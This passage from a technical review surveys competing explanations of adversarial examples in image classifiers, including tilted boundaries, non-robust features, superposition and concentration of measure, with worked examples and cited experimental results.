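This is a good argument against the simple rule that more pixels make a model more vulnerable, but it is weaker against the linear account as a whole, because the enlarged images mostly repeat information from the small ones. When the contributions to the original score partly cancel, that score can grow more slowly than n, so the perturbation's effect grows relative to it.

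The perturbations also look different for linear and deep models. Those that fool a linear MNIST classifier are visible and resemble an average 3 minus an average 7. The linear account doesn't explain why the perturbations that fool a deep network on photographs are faint and look like noise.

### A tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin's alternative is based on the fact that real images fill only a thin sheet in the space of all possible images. The boundary between classes has to cross this sheet in the right place, but ordinary data hardly constrain the angle at which it crosses. If the boundary tilts until it lies almost along the sheet, every image is close to it.

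An example with two inputs shows this. Suppose the first input is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is always near 0, with a standard deviation of 0.001. An upright boundary uses only the first input and lies at a distance of 1 from a typical point. Tilting it by 89° reduces the distance to cos 89°, or about 0.017. The tilted boundary still separates the classes, because a point would cross it only if its second input were about 17 standard deviations from zero, which almost never happens in the data. An attacker can easily change the second input by that much.

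Tanay and Griffin calculate a similar case for data that follow a bell curve in each direction, with a variance of 1 along the sheet and 0.000001 across it. Two boundaries, one tilted by 9° and the other by 81°, label only 0.2% of points differently.

Overfitting can cause the tilt. With 5% of the black-and-white images replaced by pure noise, a classifier with a suitable penalty on large weights stayed within 3° of the untilted boundary. Without the penalty, the classifier correctly separated even the noise images in the training set, and its boundary tilted by 87°. Barely visible perturbations that looked like noise then fooled it, much like those that fool deep networks. On MNIST 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty increased the tilt from 4° to 83°, and the test error was lowest at a penalty between these extremes.

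Rescaling the data can have the same effect. When Tanay and Griffin gave every MNIST pixel the same variance, the classifier put most of its weight on pixels near the edge of the image, which are almost always black. Its test error fell to 1.2%, but an attacker could now change its prediction without altering the digit.

Tilting therefore explains how a classifier can be both accurate and vulnerable without any pockets. Tanay and Griffin demonstrate this only for linear classifiers and present the extension to deep networks as a hypothesis. Their linear results show that accuracy does not reliably predict vulnerability. Galloway and colleagues found the same when they trained twelve versions of a linear classifier on 3s and 7s. The version with the highest test accuracy was the easiest to attack.

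### How wide is the harmful region?

One way to test whether an adversarial image is isolated is to add noise to it. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers: a linear classifier and a convolutional network on MNIST, and OverFeat on ImageNet. They added random noise to each image 100 times at each noise level, with variances from 1/32 to 32 times that of the original perturbation.

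The noise had to be considerably stronger than the original perturbation before all the noisy copies lost the wrong label. If each adversarial image had been in a pocket smaller than the noise, nearly every copy would have fallen outside it. The correctly labelled originals were even more stable. On ImageNet, the copies of an image tended either to all keep its label or to all lose it.

These results rule out very fine pockets for most of the images, but they don't show that the regions are compact. Just past a flat boundary, random noise of any strength moves at most half the copies back across it. Noise is also a poor test of whether the region is narrow in a few directions.

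Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, instead counted how many perpendicular directions lead to an error. For a flat boundary at distance r and an L2 limit of ε, we can work out the answer. A perturbation of length ε crosses the boundary only if at least a fraction r/ε of its length points along the shortest route. For perpendicular directions, the squares of these fractions add up to at most 1. The largest possible number of harmful directions is therefore

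k = (ε/r)²

rounded down, and never more than the number of inputs. With r = 1 and ε = 5, there are 25.

Tramèr and colleagues used the gradient to construct such directions for real networks, tested which caused errors, and then tried them on a second network. They also tested random perturbations from the space that the harmful directions span. The table gives their results on MNIST with an L2 limit of 5.

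| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful directions, first network | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Those that also fool the second network | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random perturbations that fool the first | 99% | 80% |
| Random perturbations that fool the second | 89% | 63% |

For the most vulnerable images they found over 200 directions, so the errors are neither isolated points nor confined to a single line. The count is the number of perpendicular directions that reach the harmful region within a given distance limit, and it depends heavily on that limit. Under the flat-boundary formula, halving the limit would cut 44 directions to 11. The count differs from the dimension of the region, which for a flat boundary is the same as that of the input space. A limit of 5 is also large, since Goodfellow found a 7 and a 9 only 3.21 apart.

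An appendix to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) extends the idea to L∞ perturbations, in which every pixel moves up or down by ε. It constructs k perpendicular patterns, each of which matches the sign of the gradient on a fraction (1 + 1/√k)/2 of the pixels. With 25 patterns, each matches on 60% of the pixels. If the loss is linear and its gradient has the same magnitude at every pixel, each of these patterns raises the loss by a fifth as much as the best perturbation does.

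### Where the linear picture fails

A ReLU network is exactly linear within small regions of its input space. Tramèr and colleagues restricted a search for harmful directions to the region containing the original image. The search still found an error for 93% of the images, but it found only 2.58 perpendicular harmful directions on average, compared with 44.28 without the restriction. Only 17% of the errors it found fooled the second network. Most of the harmful directions therefore involve points outside this region, where the network's slopes are different.

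*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the straight path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many linear regions, and that paths in the FGSM direction cross significantly more than paths in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear account. That conclusion is too strong, because the account requires only approximate linearity. The size of the slope changes therefore matters more than their number, and a path can cross many regions whose slopes are nearly the same.

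Mądry and colleagues found clearer evidence that the change is substantial. In their restart experiment, some harmful perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so a small step along them lowers the loss. If the loss were linear, such perturbations could not be harmful. The perturbations also became less aligned with the gradient as the limit grew. Mądry and colleagues conclude that counting directions aligned with the gradient misses some of the available attacks.

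The many separate peaks also suggest that the loss isn't linear, since a linear loss has only one peak in an L∞ ball unless some slopes are zero. Yet the loss stayed high along the lines between peaks, which is hard to reconcile with adversarial examples lying in isolated pockets. This doesn't prove that the peaks belong to one connected adversarial region, because the loss can be high at a point that isn't misclassified.

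*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that different networks' gradients are almost perpendicular for most images, although the networks share many adversarial examples. If the networks all resembled the same linear classifier, their gradients should point in similar directions. But a slight alignment can matter in so many dimensions. Two random directions in the space of 224×224 colour photographs have a typical cosine of only 0.0026, so a cosine of 0.05, though close to zero, would be about 19 times as large.

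### Where the pockets are real

Something close to the rational-number picture provably holds in one setting, where some training labels are wrong and a classifier fits every label exactly, which is called interpolation. The classifier must then make a mistake at every mislabelled training point, and usually in a small region around it.

Belkin's *Fit without fear* (2021) gives an example with a triangle whose corners are training points. The correct label is 1 everywhere, but one corner is mislabelled −1. At each point inside the triangle, the classifier returns the sign of a weighted average of the corner labels. It is wrong wherever the mislabelled corner has more than half the weight. This region is a half-size copy of the triangle, with a quarter of its area.

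In d dimensions, the same shape has d + 1 corners and the basin fills 1/2^d of its volume, which is about a thousandth in 10 dimensions and a millionth in 20. The basin still extends halfway along every edge from the bad corner, so here too a region with a tiny volume can extend far.

*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) proves that a classifier's errors can become rare while remaining close to every input. The proof assumes that labels everywhere in the input space have some chance of being wrong, and that the classifier fits its training data exactly but approaches the best possible classifier as the data grow. The total probability of inputs where the two classifiers disagree then shrinks to zero. But for any distance, however small, enough data make it nearly certain that every input lies within that distance of such a disagreement.

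The proof of the second part covers the space with a finite number of balls of radius ε. With enough data, each ball almost certainly contains a mislabelled training point, where the classifier is wrong, so every point in the ball is at most 2ε away from an error. Belkin compares the errors to raisins in bread, which are spread throughout the loaf but take up almost none of its volume.

This supplies the mechanism that Tanay and Griffin found missing, but only with a great deal of data. Dividing each MNIST pixel's range into two halves gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, about 10²³⁶, but MNIST has only 60,000 training images. Real digits occupy a much thinner part of the space, so fewer images are needed, but the theorem doesn't establish how many fewer, or that a gradient leads to the basins. Both papers point out that attacks find adversarial examples easily in practice, but closeness alone doesn't guarantee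 that.

Pockets can also arise without wrong labels. In *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021) fit polynomials to two correctly labelled points, a negative one at 0 and a positive one at 1. The prediction changes sign only once, at the midpoint, with one family of polynomials, but with Chebyshev polynomials it changes sign three times at degree 3 and 29 times at degree 29. The wrong intervals therefore become narrower and more numerous as the degree rises. Unlike the raisins, they together cover about half the line or more, so this classifier would also fail an ordinary test.

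A classifier can also be vulnerable without fitting noisy labels. One of Szegedy and colleagues' linear classifiers mislabelled some of its own training images, but it was about as easy to fool as a network that fitted its training labels perfectly. Belkin accepts that there are other explanations and thinks it plausible that several mathematical effects combine.

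## Why do trained networks have these weaknesses at all?

Rare harmful perturbations barely affect the average loss, so ordinary training doesn't remove a network's vulnerability to them. But it would be just as unlikely to change a robust classifier, so something else must explain why training so often produces a fragile one. Researchers have looked for the cause in the data, the number of training examples, the geometry of high-dimensional space, the network's architecture, and how networks store information.

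### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain faint patterns that really do predict the label, and that networks rely on them because they work. In their terms, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes labelled 1 and −1, a feature is useful if

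E[ y f(x) ] > 0

and it is robustly useful if it still points the right way on average under the worst allowed perturbation:

E[ min over δ ∈ Δ of y f(x + δ) ] > 0

A feature that is useful but has a negative average under attack is a "non-robust feature".

Suppose every cat photograph contains a faint checkerboard that lightens half the pixels by 0.01 and darkens the rest by 0.01, and every dog photograph contains the reverse. Let f be the strength of the pattern divided by 0.01, so that it is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attacker with an L∞ radius of 8/255 can lower a cat's value from 1 to −2.1, but one with a radius of 0.005 can lower it only to 0.5. The feature is non-robust for the first perturbation set and robust for the second, so whether a feature is robust depends on Δ as well as on the images.

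Ilyas and colleagues also study data that follow two bell curves, one per class. For example, the first input might average 1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and the second 0.01 or −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The second input is more reliable because its averages are two standard deviations from zero rather than one. The most accurate classifier gives it a weight of 400 and the first input a weight of 1, and is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can shift the second input by 0.02 reduces that to 9%. A classifier that ignores the second input is right about 84% of the time, with or without the attack. This resembles Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, except that their thin direction carried no information about the label, while the second input here carries most of it.

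The main experiment tests whether real photographs contain such features.

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Give each training image a new target label, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends each class to another.
3. Perturb the image slightly until the network assigns it the target label.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the perturbed images, using the target labels as if they were correct.
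5. Test the new network on unaltered images with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, because a picture that still shows a dog might be labelled "cat". The table gives the new network's accuracy on unaltered test images. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's categories into a few broad ones.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
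| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, targets set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence, even though its accuracy is the lowest. If the rule labels every dog "cat", a network that learned from the visible shape of a dog would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The network in the last row could reach 43.7% only by learning something from the perturbations that also holds for ordinary photographs.

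In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from the data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the training image. Ordinary training on these new images produced a network with good accuracy and some robustness. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) take this as evidence that no part of ordinary training makes networks fragile on every dataset.

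### Are the features real?

In one of several published replies, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the new networks had learned from robust features after all. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. After random relabelling, the images labelled "cat" are an even mix of cats and dogs, so the feature averages 0 across them. Pushing each image towards "cat" raises that average to 0.1, which is enough for a network to learn from.

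Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. With the random targets, it labelled 23.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. With the fixed rule, its accuracy was only 6.8%. Leakage therefore explains part of the random-target result, but Goh found no sign of it in the fixed-rule result, which matters most for the argument.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain no useful features. The attack lowers the target network's loss on the wrong label while also keeping ten other networks correct:

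minimise loss(target network, wrong label) + average loss(ten other networks, correct label)

Under an L∞ limit of 8/255, this attack fooled the target network on 98.6% of CIFAR-10 images, almost as often as ordinary PGD did. But only 0.8% of the attacks made a freshly trained network give the same wrong label, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelled-image experiment with the fixed rule. Training on the PGD images gave 23.7% accuracy on unaltered images, while training on the new attack's images gave 2.5%.

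Nakkiran also constructed a task with no fragile direction in the data. The images are nearly all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can resist L∞ changes of up to 0.9. But after a ResNet18, a common image network, had fit 99.9% of 10,000 training labels, changes of 0.01 flipped its predictions on almost every test image. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data. The fragility came from fitting the wrong labels, much as in Belkin's triangle.

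Ilyas and colleagues accept both results. They reply that they meant only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do, so fixing the "bugs" won't be enough.

Nakkiran criticises the definition of a non-robust feature, pointing out that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. For example, if one corner pixel is always black, we can add 1,000 times that pixel's brightness to any robust feature. The new feature is just as useful, but a tiny change to that pixel can break it. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows this, but argue that such features can't explain the fixed-rule result, because an attack would change only the corner pixel, and a network trained on the altered images would learn nothing that helps with ordinary ones.

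Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features help networks that learn without labels. They made one image set containing mainly robust features and another containing mainly non-robust ones, and trained networks on each in four ways: using labels, matching altered versions of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. For each method, they measured how accurately a linear classifier could predict the true label from the network's activations, then divided that by the accuracy after training on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four fractions was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On TinyImageNet, it was 0.672 and 0.134.

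Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. The evidence for this is good, but the features still predicted the labels of new photographs, which is what Ilyas and colleagues mean by "useful". Learning a faint pattern may not help a model fill in missing patches, even if the pattern predicts the label well.

Their tests do weaken the claim about robust data. They repeated the second experiment and attacked the resulting networks with AutoAttack. When the images came from an L2-robust network, accuracy was 18.9% at an L2 radius of 0.5, so cleaning the data helps, but far less than adversarial training does.

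*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests a less sharp division between robust and non-robust features. It hypothesises that non-robust features respond to small patterns that usually occur as parts of larger, recognisable ones, so an attacker can trigger these features by altering only the small pattern.

### Too few examples

A network may also be fragile because it has seen too little data to learn a robust rule. Schmidt and others studied this in 2018 using two classes, each following a bell curve in d dimensions. Suppose d is 10,000 and each input averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 5. The sum of the inputs then reliably identifies the class, even though no single input does.

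A linear classifier can be trained on one positive example by using the example's 10,000 values as weights. On a new positive example, the score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is wrong only about once in 20,000 tries. But most of each weight is noise from the training example. The weights have an average size of about 4.1, so an L∞ attack of radius 0.5 can lower the score by 0.5 × 4.1 × 10,000, or about 20,000, and almost always succeeds.

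Averaging 25 examples cancels most of the noise. The average size of the weights falls to about 1.2, so the same attack lowers the score by only about 5,800, to about 4,200, which is nearly six standard deviations above zero. Schmidt and others proved that every learning method needs extra data in this setting. The requirement grows at least as fast as √d, according to the summary of their result in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026).

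This fits with the fact that the top RobustBench models rely on huge synthetic training sets. But a shortage of data can't fully explain the levelling-off that Bartoldson and colleagues predicted, since part of it would remain even with unlimited data. The theorem assumes that the data follow bell curves, and real images could need much more data or much less.

### Errors close to every point

Another group of theorems makes no assumption about how a classifier learns. These theorems start from the fact that in a space with many dimensions, a set with a small but fixed share of the volume can be close to almost every point.

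Gilmer, Metz and others demonstrated this in 2018 with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3. Suppose a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere. The arrangement that keeps its errors furthest from typical points is a single round cap at one end. Each coordinate of a random point on this sphere has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or 0.045, so the distance from a typical point to the cap is about

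−Φ⁻¹(μ) / √500

At an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.10. At one in a million, it is still only 0.21, although two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart. The error rate would have to fall to about one in 100 billion for the distance to exceed 0.3, the gap between the classes. A gradient search could still find errors in networks that had made none on millions of random points.

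The theorem applies to classifiers that make some errors, but it doesn't explain why they make them. A classifier that compares the distance from the centre with 1.15 makes no errors on these data, so there are none for an attacker to reach.

Shafahi and others, in work from the same year, allowed data anywhere in the cube of possible images. If a classifier gives one label to no more than half the cube, then all but a small share of that class's images are either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of an image with a different label. The exceptional share is at most

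V × exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

where V is the highest density of the class, measured against an even spread over the cube. For an even spread, V is 1, and at ε = 1 the exceptions make up at most 0.7%. For comparison, two random points in the CIFAR-10 cube are typically 22.6 apart.

The assumption that V is moderate probably fails for real images. Suppose a class is spread evenly over a region in which each of the 3,072 pixel values uses only half its range. The region occupies 1/2³⁰⁷² of the cube, so V is 2³⁰⁷², and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26. Photographs are far more concentrated than that. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the images of one CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 10 to 20 effective dimensions. Even if they were spread over a sphere in 20 dimensions, errors covering 1% of it could lie about 0.5 from a typical point instead of 0.10, so the argument would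 explain little.

Human vision is evidence against the strongest reading, that any good classifier of photographs must have adversarial examples this close. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the perturbations that fool networks don't fool people. The comparison isn't quite fair, since nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system to search for perturbations that would fool it. But people still resist the perturbations that fool ordinary networks, and adversarially trained networks resist them to some extent, so the dimension of the image space can't be the whole cause.

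### A boundary that bends around the images

In their 2021 "dimpled manifold" model, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel start instead from the idea that real images lie near a thin sheet in the space of possible images. They suggest that training first brings the decision boundary close to this sheet, then bends it gently to pass on one side of the cats and the other side of the dogs.

In a simplified picture, the images are points on a horizontal line, alternating between cats and dogs at intervals of 1. The decision boundary is a wavy curve that passes 0.1 below each cat and 0.1 above each dog, so every image is on the correct side. Moving a cat along the line until it is misclassified takes a change of 0.5, because the curve crosses the line halfway to the next dog. Moving it straight down takes a change of only 0.1 and leads to a point that resembles no real image. The bending brings the boundary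 close to the images, as tilting does in Tanay and Griffin's account, but this explanation also applies when no flat boundary could separate the classes.

Under this model, adversarial perturbations look like noise because they point away from the sheet of natural images. The model can't cover every case, because work by Stutz and others, cited by Salvatore and colleagues, found adversarial examples on the sheet as well. The errors that Gilmer and others found on their spheres also lay among the data.

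### Networks with random weights

A network can have nearby adversarial examples before it has learned anything. The simplest case is a linear classifier with d random weights. Its score is small for almost any input x, because positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. The decision boundary typically lies at a distance of about

‖x‖₂ / √d

from the input. If a typical pixel value is 0.5, this distance is 0.5 for an image of any size. On CIFAR-10, that equals the usual L2 radius. On a 224 × 224 colour photograph, it amounts to about a third of a brightness level per value.

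Daniely and Shacham proved in 2020 that random fully connected ReLU networks behave similarly if they have a fixed number of layers and each layer is narrower than the one before. Later work removed the restriction on width. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extends the result to convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. For any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step changes the output's sign with probability at least 95%, and the step's length doesn't grow with the image's size.

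The proof combines three facts about such networks. With high probability, the output lies between −a and a for some constant a, the gradient at the input has a length of at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Anyone who follows the gradient over that distance therefore meets a slope of at least 2C/3 all the way, and changes the output by at least

(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3

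This exceeds a, so the sign flips. A slightly longer argument shows that one straight step is also enough. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, widths that don't grow much from layer to layer, and a smooth activation function, which excludes plain ReLU.

An untrained network hasn't learned to classify anything, so changing the sign of its output isn't an error in the usual sense. The theorems describe networks before training. They make it plausible that ordinary training never moves the boundary far from most images, but they don't prove that it must stay close. Adversarial training starts from the same kind of random weights and moves the boundary further away, so the architecture permits at least some robustness.

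### More features than dimensions

In research on the inner workings of networks, a "feature" is a direction in a layer's activations that represents some property of the input, such as the presence of fur. Elhage and others showed in 2022 that a small network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that aren't perpendicular, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly changes the readings of the others, but this does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once.

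An attacker can activate many features a little and let these side effects add up. Suppose 100 features, each with a direction of length 1, are spread evenly over 20 dimensions. The squares of one feature's overlaps with all 100, including itself, then add up to 5. A perturbation of size 1 that activates only that feature raises its reading by 1. The best perturbation of the same size is spread over all 100 features and raises the reading by √5, or about 2.2.

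In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was active. In general, the more features a network packed into each dimension, the more an attack disrupted its output. But vulnerability dipped where features were arranged in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement matters as well as the amount. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and features overlapped about twice as much in an ordinary network as in its robust counterpart.

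Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a full-sized network, so they compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet18. They measured superposition indirectly with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild the activations from a small number of features. The autoencoder made smaller errors on the more robust networks, as they expected if those networks use less superposition. But robust networks may also discard fine detail, which could make their activations easier to rebuild whether or not they use less superposition.

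They also counted active features in the last stage of the network. Clean images activated 126 on average and PGD images 351, which fits the idea that attacks work by activating many features slightly. FGSM images activated only 128, so either that pattern isn't necessary for an attack or it appears only in stronger attacks.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made the prediction more exact. In their artificial task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. A linear network has to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. If W is the matrix that maps inputs to this layer, and w_s and w_t are the directions the network uses to score the correct class and the wrong one, the best L2 perturbation points along

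Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

PGD found nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at any perturbation size tested. Because the task defines the true label of every altered input, a changed prediction counted only if it was wrong. This result depends on the task, because a linear network with enough dimensions can solve it exactly, which is not true of classifying photographs.

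Stevinson and colleagues then put a narrow layer before the last layer of vision transformers. For each successful attack, they measured how far the perturbation pushed every other class's score and compared this with the change predicted from the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Without the narrow layer, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

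Part of this correlation follows from algebra. Each score is a weighted sum of the narrow layer's activations, so an attack that moves those activations from the correct class's direction towards the wrong class's will also change the other scores in proportion to their overlaps. In two dimensions, an attack can move the activations in few other ways. The low figure at ten dimensions also suggests that overlap between class directions accounts for little of the attack in a network with room for all its classes. Superposition in earlier layers might still matter, but these tests don't measure it. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

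### Concepts that cover almost everything

Salvatore and colleagues look at the whole set of images to which a network gives a label with more than 90% confidence. To sample the set for "cat", they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident that it sees a cat. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in, using the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along perpendicular axes:

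effective dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If two axes have a variance of 1 and a third has 0.01, this gives 2.02, so minor variation hardly counts.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the effective dimension was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. A set that extends in so many directions tends to pass close to any given point. In the simplest version of the argument, the average squared distance from a random image to a flat sheet of dimension d is (3072 − d)/6, which is about 509 when d is 20 and 2 when d is 3,060. The image-and-caption model CLIP gave similar results, and its set for a caption of random letters was as large as its set for "a photo of a bedroom".

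Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, dimension fell as robustness rose, to about 250 for the most robust. Most samples looked like noise, but a few from the robust networks' lowest-dimensional classes were recognisable as a deer, a dog or a horse.

The measurements don't establish Salvatore and colleagues' conclusion that networks can't become robust without reducing these dimensions. The samples begin as noise, which already varies almost equally in every direction. If a small change to the noise is enough to make the network confident, most of the noise remains, and the effective dimension is almost automatically high. Dimension and distance are therefore partly the same measurement. Tanay and Griffin's robust linear classifier is also a counterexample. It accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary, a set with the full number of dimensions, yet its training images are far from that boundary.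 The result describes fragile networks well, but it doesn't explain why training gives them such large sets.

### Which explanations predict transfer?

The explanations also differ on when an adversarial example should fool a network other than the one the attacker used.

| Proposed cause | Should an attack fool a separately trained network? |
|---|---|
| Predictive but fragile patterns | Yes, if both networks learned the same patterns |
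| Noise from a small training set, or wrong labels | Rarely, if the training sets differ |
| Errors close to every point | No prediction |
| A boundary bent around the images | Only if both boundaries bend in similar directions |
| Random weights | Rarely |
| Superposition | Yes, if both networks arrange their features alike |
| Very large concept sets | No prediction |

The small-sample example illustrates the second row. An attack computed for the first classifier lowers that classifier's score by about 20,000. It lowers the score of another classifier, trained on a different positive example, by only about 800 out of 10,000, because the noise in the two sets of weights is unrelated. Attacks transfer even less between two random linear classifiers. On a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation aimed at one typically has about 1/55 as much effect on the other.

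Szegedy et al. and Tramèr et al. found that real attacks transfer much better than that. Chance alone in the initial weights or the choice of training images can't account for this, so the networks must have learned something in common.

Ilyas and colleagues tested their explanation by training five network designs on the mislabelled images from the fixed-rule experiment. Designs that learned more from those images were also more vulnerable to attacks computed on the original network. Nakkiran's attacks fit the same pattern, since they hardly transferred and new networks learned almost nothing from them. Li and colleagues found that attacks passed easily between different designs trained with labels but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the design was the same. This doesn't refute the explanation, but it limits it to networks that learn the same things from a shared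 dataset.

Stevinson and colleagues controlled how similarly two networks arranged their features by changing the correlations between inputs for different classes. When those inputs were unrelated, each training run arranged its features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to the other. When classes were active together in pairs, 33% transferred. When a stronger pattern of correlations forced nearly the same arrangement on every run, 98% transferred.

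The superposition and fragile-features explanations are partly compatible, because in both the data determine what networks have in common. Gorton and Lewis explain the mislabelled-image experiment by proposing that the perturbations carry overlapping traces of features that are useful on ordinary images. Superposition also fits with a decision boundary close to the image sheet. Natural images rarely activate features in the combinations an attacker needs, so the attack has to leave the sheet.

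The stronger versions of these explanations do compete. A network with more room for its features should still learn fragile patterns in the data, so it should remain vulnerable if those patterns are the main cause. If superposition is the main cause, as Gorton and Lewis think possible, the extra room should make the network much more robust on the same data. Testing this means changing the amount of superposition in a realistic network while keeping its accuracy and training data the same. Nobody has done that convincingly for photographs. Gorton and Lewis could change only the robustness of their ResNet18, and Stevinson and colleagues' narrowest layer cut their CIFAR-10 transformer's accuracy from 89% to 59%.
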